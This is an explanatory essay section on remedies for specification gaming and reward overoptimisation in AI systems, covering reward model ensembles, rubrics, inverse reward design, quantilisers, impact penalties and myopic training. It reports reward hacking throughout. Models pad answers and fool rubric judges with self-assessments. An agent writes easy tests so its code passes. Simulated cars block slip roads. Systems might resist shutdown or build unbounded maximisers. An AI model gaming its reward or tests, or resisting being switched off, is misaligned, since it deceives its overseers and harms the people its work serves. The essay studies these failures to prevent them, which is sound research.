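Banning one bad method at a time tends to lead Bostrom's machine to the next-worst one. Clear instructions and inoculation prompting have made language models game their tasks less often, but have not stopped them. Researchers have also proposed more general remedies, which improve the objective, leave the system unsure what its objective is, or limit how hard it pursues any objective.

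### Changing the measure before it fails

After proving that omitted attributes fall to their minimum values, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked what happens if people can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case people gain nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of freedom for a tiny gain in safety as soon as it starts, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing and reduces an omitted attribute only to put the freed resources into one the proxy includes.

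People should then choose what to count by its sensitivity, which is the utility an attribute adds for each extra unit of resources:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the example where each further point of safety or freedom takes twice as many resources as the last, suppose a system that maximises safety has reached 4 points of safety and 2 of freedom. A unit of resources now adds four times as much utility if it goes to freedom than if it goes to safety. If people switch the proxy to freedom, the system moves resources from safety to freedom, and total utility rises from 6 towards its maximum of 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that including the most sensitive attributes in the proxy guarantees an improvement as long as the world stays close to its present state. People must therefore be able to update the proxy faster than the system changes the world, and the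 system must not stop them.

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this remedy requires. To calculate the sensitivity of freedom, they would have to measure both freedom and its contribution to everything they value. He considers a less demanding version, in which people only have to notice whether life is getting better or worse, stop the system when it gets worse, and try a better proxy. He finds this plausible for public policy, but the harm may appear late or have another cause, such as a natural disaster, and an AI system may resist being switched off.

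### Several reward models at once

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models. The table applies each method to two invented answers.

| | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
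|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Padded answer | 4, 4, 4, 4, 14 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

The average favours the padded answer because one faulty model loves it. The other two methods favour the sound one.

Coste and colleagues repeated the OpenAI experiment on overoptimisation with smaller open models, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when labels were reversed. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Eliminating it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably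 reduced performance.

The main drawback is having to train and run the extra reward models. According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three separate outputs can do about as well as three full reward models, with less training.

An ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake. If all five models scored the padded answer 14, every method in the table would choose it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several tricks that worked on every member of their ensembles. Ensembles did better when their members had learned to predict text in separate training runs than when the members differed only in their final training, as in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. However, separate runs take far more computation. An ensemble also can't supply a value that nobody measured, so combining five different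 counts of violent deaths would still leave out freedom.

### Written principles and rubrics

Language models have made it possible to state an objective in prose. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and relies on the model's judgement, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. A request for peace plainly excludes solitary confinement when read alongside such a document. But training still has to turn the prose into changes in the network. One way is to have a model rank possible answers by how well they follow the principles, which makes the ranking a proxy for the principles.

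No published experiment seems to isolate the constitution's effect on specification gaming. Claude models have had low rates of it in several comparisons, though not all, and training against known tricks may explain those rates just as well as the constitution does.

Researchers have better evidence about rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) sets out, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

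reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric can cover many more attributes than a single count can. In the safety and freedom example, including freedom at even a quarter of its proper weight was enough to prevent a net loss, so wider coverage could help a great deal.

Models have nevertheless learned to exploit rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. The trained model wrote longer answers packed with claims, which met more of these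 criteria but fewer of the criteria about what to avoid. A stock disclaimer can just as easily meet a criterion that rewards advice to see a doctor. The judges without a rubric may have had biases, but the disagreement is too large to dismiss.

Models can also exploit the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models added long assessments of their own answers to fool the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge so that they could identify when a model began to exploit them.

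Rubric Dropout tries to prevent such exploitation by removing a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model never trains on the same list of criteria twice. To check for reward hacking, its developers grade the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one judge gives higher scores. The check will miss any exploit that works equally well on both judges.

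Random removal cannot add a criterion that the rubric never had. *RubricArmor* (October 2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, on the grounds that methods applied during training leave the faults in place.

### Treating the request as evidence

Russell's own remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In his assistance approach, the machine's purpose is to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from what people say and do. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, with Russell among them, apply a similar idea to reward functions. Designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind, so the system should treat it as evidence about what they wanted in those situations. By Bayes' rule,

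P(goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | goal) × P(goal)

The first term on the right is high if pursuing the stated reward in the designers' situations would have served that goal well.

Suppose officials with policing and mediation in mind ask such a system to minimize violent deaths. The system considers two goals they might have. The values below are invented.

| Plan | Value if people want only fewer deaths | Value if they also want freedom |
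|---|---|---|
| Policing and mediation | 60 | 60 |
| Confine everyone | 100 | −1,000 |

Among the methods the officials had in mind, counting deaths serves both goals equally well. The request therefore gives the system no reason to favour one goal over the other, and it keeps whatever probabilities it started with. Even if it was 90% sure that people wanted only fewer deaths, confinement would have an expected value of

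0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

so it would choose policing and mediation. It could do better still by asking. If it learned which goal people had and then chose the best plan, the expected value would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96. Russell and his colleagues argue that such a machine also has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that its plan is bad.

This works only if the system's model of people is good enough. If it gives zero probability to the goal that includes freedom, no answer can change that. If asking loses it 1 point, it stops asking once it gives more than about a 99.9% probability that people don't mind confinement, and it could reach that level by misreading them. Someone who stays indoors throughout a civil war may be terrified or may like being alone. As Cross and colleagues note, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that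 behaviour alone does not reveal the preferences of people who are not fully rational. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that inverse reward design also assumes that the stated reward leads to nearly ideal behaviour in the training environment. A designer who rewards polite smiles by mistake violates this assumption.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in simple simulated environments, where it helped to avoid side effects by planning cautiously whenever the designers' reward gave little information about a new kind of terrain. Such caution may lead the robot to avoid harmless paths as well as dangerous ones. Language models could supply a much better starting model of human preferences than was available in 2017. Developers would still have to make the system act on that model, and if they did this by rewarding the system for seeming helpful, they would be relying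 on a proxy again.

### Stopping early or settling for enough

A less ambitious approach is to keep the imperfect objective but pursue it less hard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule for designers who don't know the true reward but can bound the angle between it and the proxy. The system stops optimizing as soon as its path might be more than 90 degrees from the true reward.

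In the flat version of the safety and freedom example, the system's path turns at the resource limit, where people have 3 of each, and from there it runs about 63 degrees from the proxy. If the true reward might be up to 45 degrees away on the other side, the path could be 108 degrees from it. Past 90 degrees the true reward falls, so the system stops at the turn. This is the right place to stop if people value both attributes equally, but if they care only about safety, it leaves them with 3 when they could have had 4.5. The rule stops the system in both cases because the designers cannot tell which one they are in. In experiments, the rule always prevented the true reward from falling, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

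Designers could instead tell the system to accept any plan that is good enough. Suppose the target is at most 100 violent deaths a year. Policing might achieve this one day, but confinement would achieve it too, and the rule does not determine which one the system picks. Yudkowsky points out that the choice may depend on some other part of the search. If the search favours plans that use little computer memory, for instance, it may select a short and brutal one. The system might also build a second machine that maximises without limit, since that too would be good enough.

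### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser in 2015 to fill this gap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem, a machine told to make money on the stock market that does not care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the best share q, in proportion to those probabilities. An action a with ordinary probability P(a) then has probability

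Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

and so, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under P)/q

With q at 1%, no expected harm can rise more than a hundredfold, even if the objective leaves that harm out. Suppose officials are equally likely to propose any of 100,000 plans for reducing violence, and one plan is to confine everyone. An official picking at random would choose confinement once in 100,000 times. A maximiser would choose it every time, because it scores best. The quantiliser picks at random from the best 1,000 plans, so it would choose confinement once in 1,000 times, a hundred times as often as the official.

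The table shows what the designers give up for this protection if the plans' scores follow a bell curve.

| Share q | Highest chance of a plan that officials choose once in 100,000 times | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 3.4 |
| 0.001% | Certain | 4.5 |

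Each tenfold increase in the permitted risk brings a smaller improvement, so a moderate q may be a good compromise. Cross and colleagues think their results favour designs of this kind, because tests before deployment cannot rule out catastrophic values. If every state of their 30-switch railway were equally likely beforehand, and the system wrongly valued one disastrous state above all the others, a 1% quantiliser would choose that state about once in ten million times.

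The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. People propose terrible things, and a proposal that is harmless when it comes from an official who cannot carry it out may be deadly when it comes from a machine that can. The risk also grows with repeated use. A system that took a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

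Quantilising makes good surprises rare as well as bad ones. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose its famous move against Lee Sedol about once in 10,000 times. A 1% quantiliser imitating human players would have played it at most once in 100 times.

Best-of-n selection, which OpenAI used in its overoptimisation experiments, gives a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n that the model writes, so selecting from 100 answers makes any given answer at most 100 times as likely as it was from the original model. That is reassuring if the original model almost never writes disastrous answers, but it doesn't protect against flaws that are already common.

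### Penalties for impact and for unfamiliar behaviour

Another way to protect the things an objective omits is to penalise the robot for changing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and its proxy values the included attributes as people do, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the safety and freedom example, such a robot would put the spare resources into safety and then stop, leaving people almost as well off as they could be.

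But designers would need to tell the robot what to leave alone, and they left those attributes out of the objective because nobody could list or measure them. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2017 to penalise the difference between the world with the AI and the world as it would have been without it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that no known formula captured what people mean by a low impact, and there still seems to be no good one. In the case of the peace request, ending the world's wars by negotiation would change billions of lives, so a penalty strict enough to prevent confinement might also prevent peace.

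Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalise unfamiliar behaviour instead. They start from a base policy, an existing way of doing the task, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. The proxy is hackable if maximising it leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a fair proxy for short journey times while people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the slip roads, so that motorway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

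Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where r is the correlation and each gain is in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the familiar ones. With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 if χ² is 1, but guarantees nothing if χ² is 4. They therefore subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward.

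The usual KL penalty in RLHF differs in two ways. It compares only the choices two policies make in each situation, and small differences can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time to save money stayed close to the base policy in its choices, while the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The KL penalty also rises slowly when a policy does something that used to be extremely rare. In the example based on Kwa and colleagues' theorem, this kept the model's KL divergence close to zero as its high-scoring outputs became rarer and their scores larger, while χ² would have grown from about 100,000 to 100 million.

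The table gives the true reward in five tests, where higher is better and each row has its own scale.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
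| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy gave worse results than the base policy in every task without a penalty, and better results in every task with the new penalty. The new penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks but only 11% in the pandemic task, probably because the base policy there was far from the best one and the penalty discourages moving away from it. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each method was reported at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and designers normally can't see the true reward.

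For a chatbot that gives single answers, situations and choices are equivalent, so the new penalty improved RLHF only slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between them to matter more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Which remedies developers use

Companies publish only part of how they train their models, so any account of their methods in 2026 is incomplete. The KL penalty has long been standard in RLHF, and rubric rewards are now widespread. The RubricArmor paper lists ensembles among the prevalent defences against overoptimisation. Anthropic uses its constitution and inoculation prompting. Quantilisers, general impact penalties and inverse reward design seem to have stayed mostly in research, though quantilisers resemble best-of-n selection.

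One reason not to limit how hard an agent optimises is that the agent would perform worse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects a general limit because it would weaken the agent's planning on every task, including those where the objective is sound. DeepMind does not expect the gain in safety to justify that loss.

DeepMind is more hopeful about shortening the horizon over which training rewards an agent, and cites work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent writes tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training can teach it to write easy tests, because its program is then more likely to pass and be rewarded. In their method, an overseer rates each step by how sensible it looks, and later results do not affect the reward for earlier steps. The agent then gains nothing from preparing a trick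 several steps ahead unless the overseer approves of the preparation. But it also receives little reward for a good step whose benefit the overseer cannot foresee.
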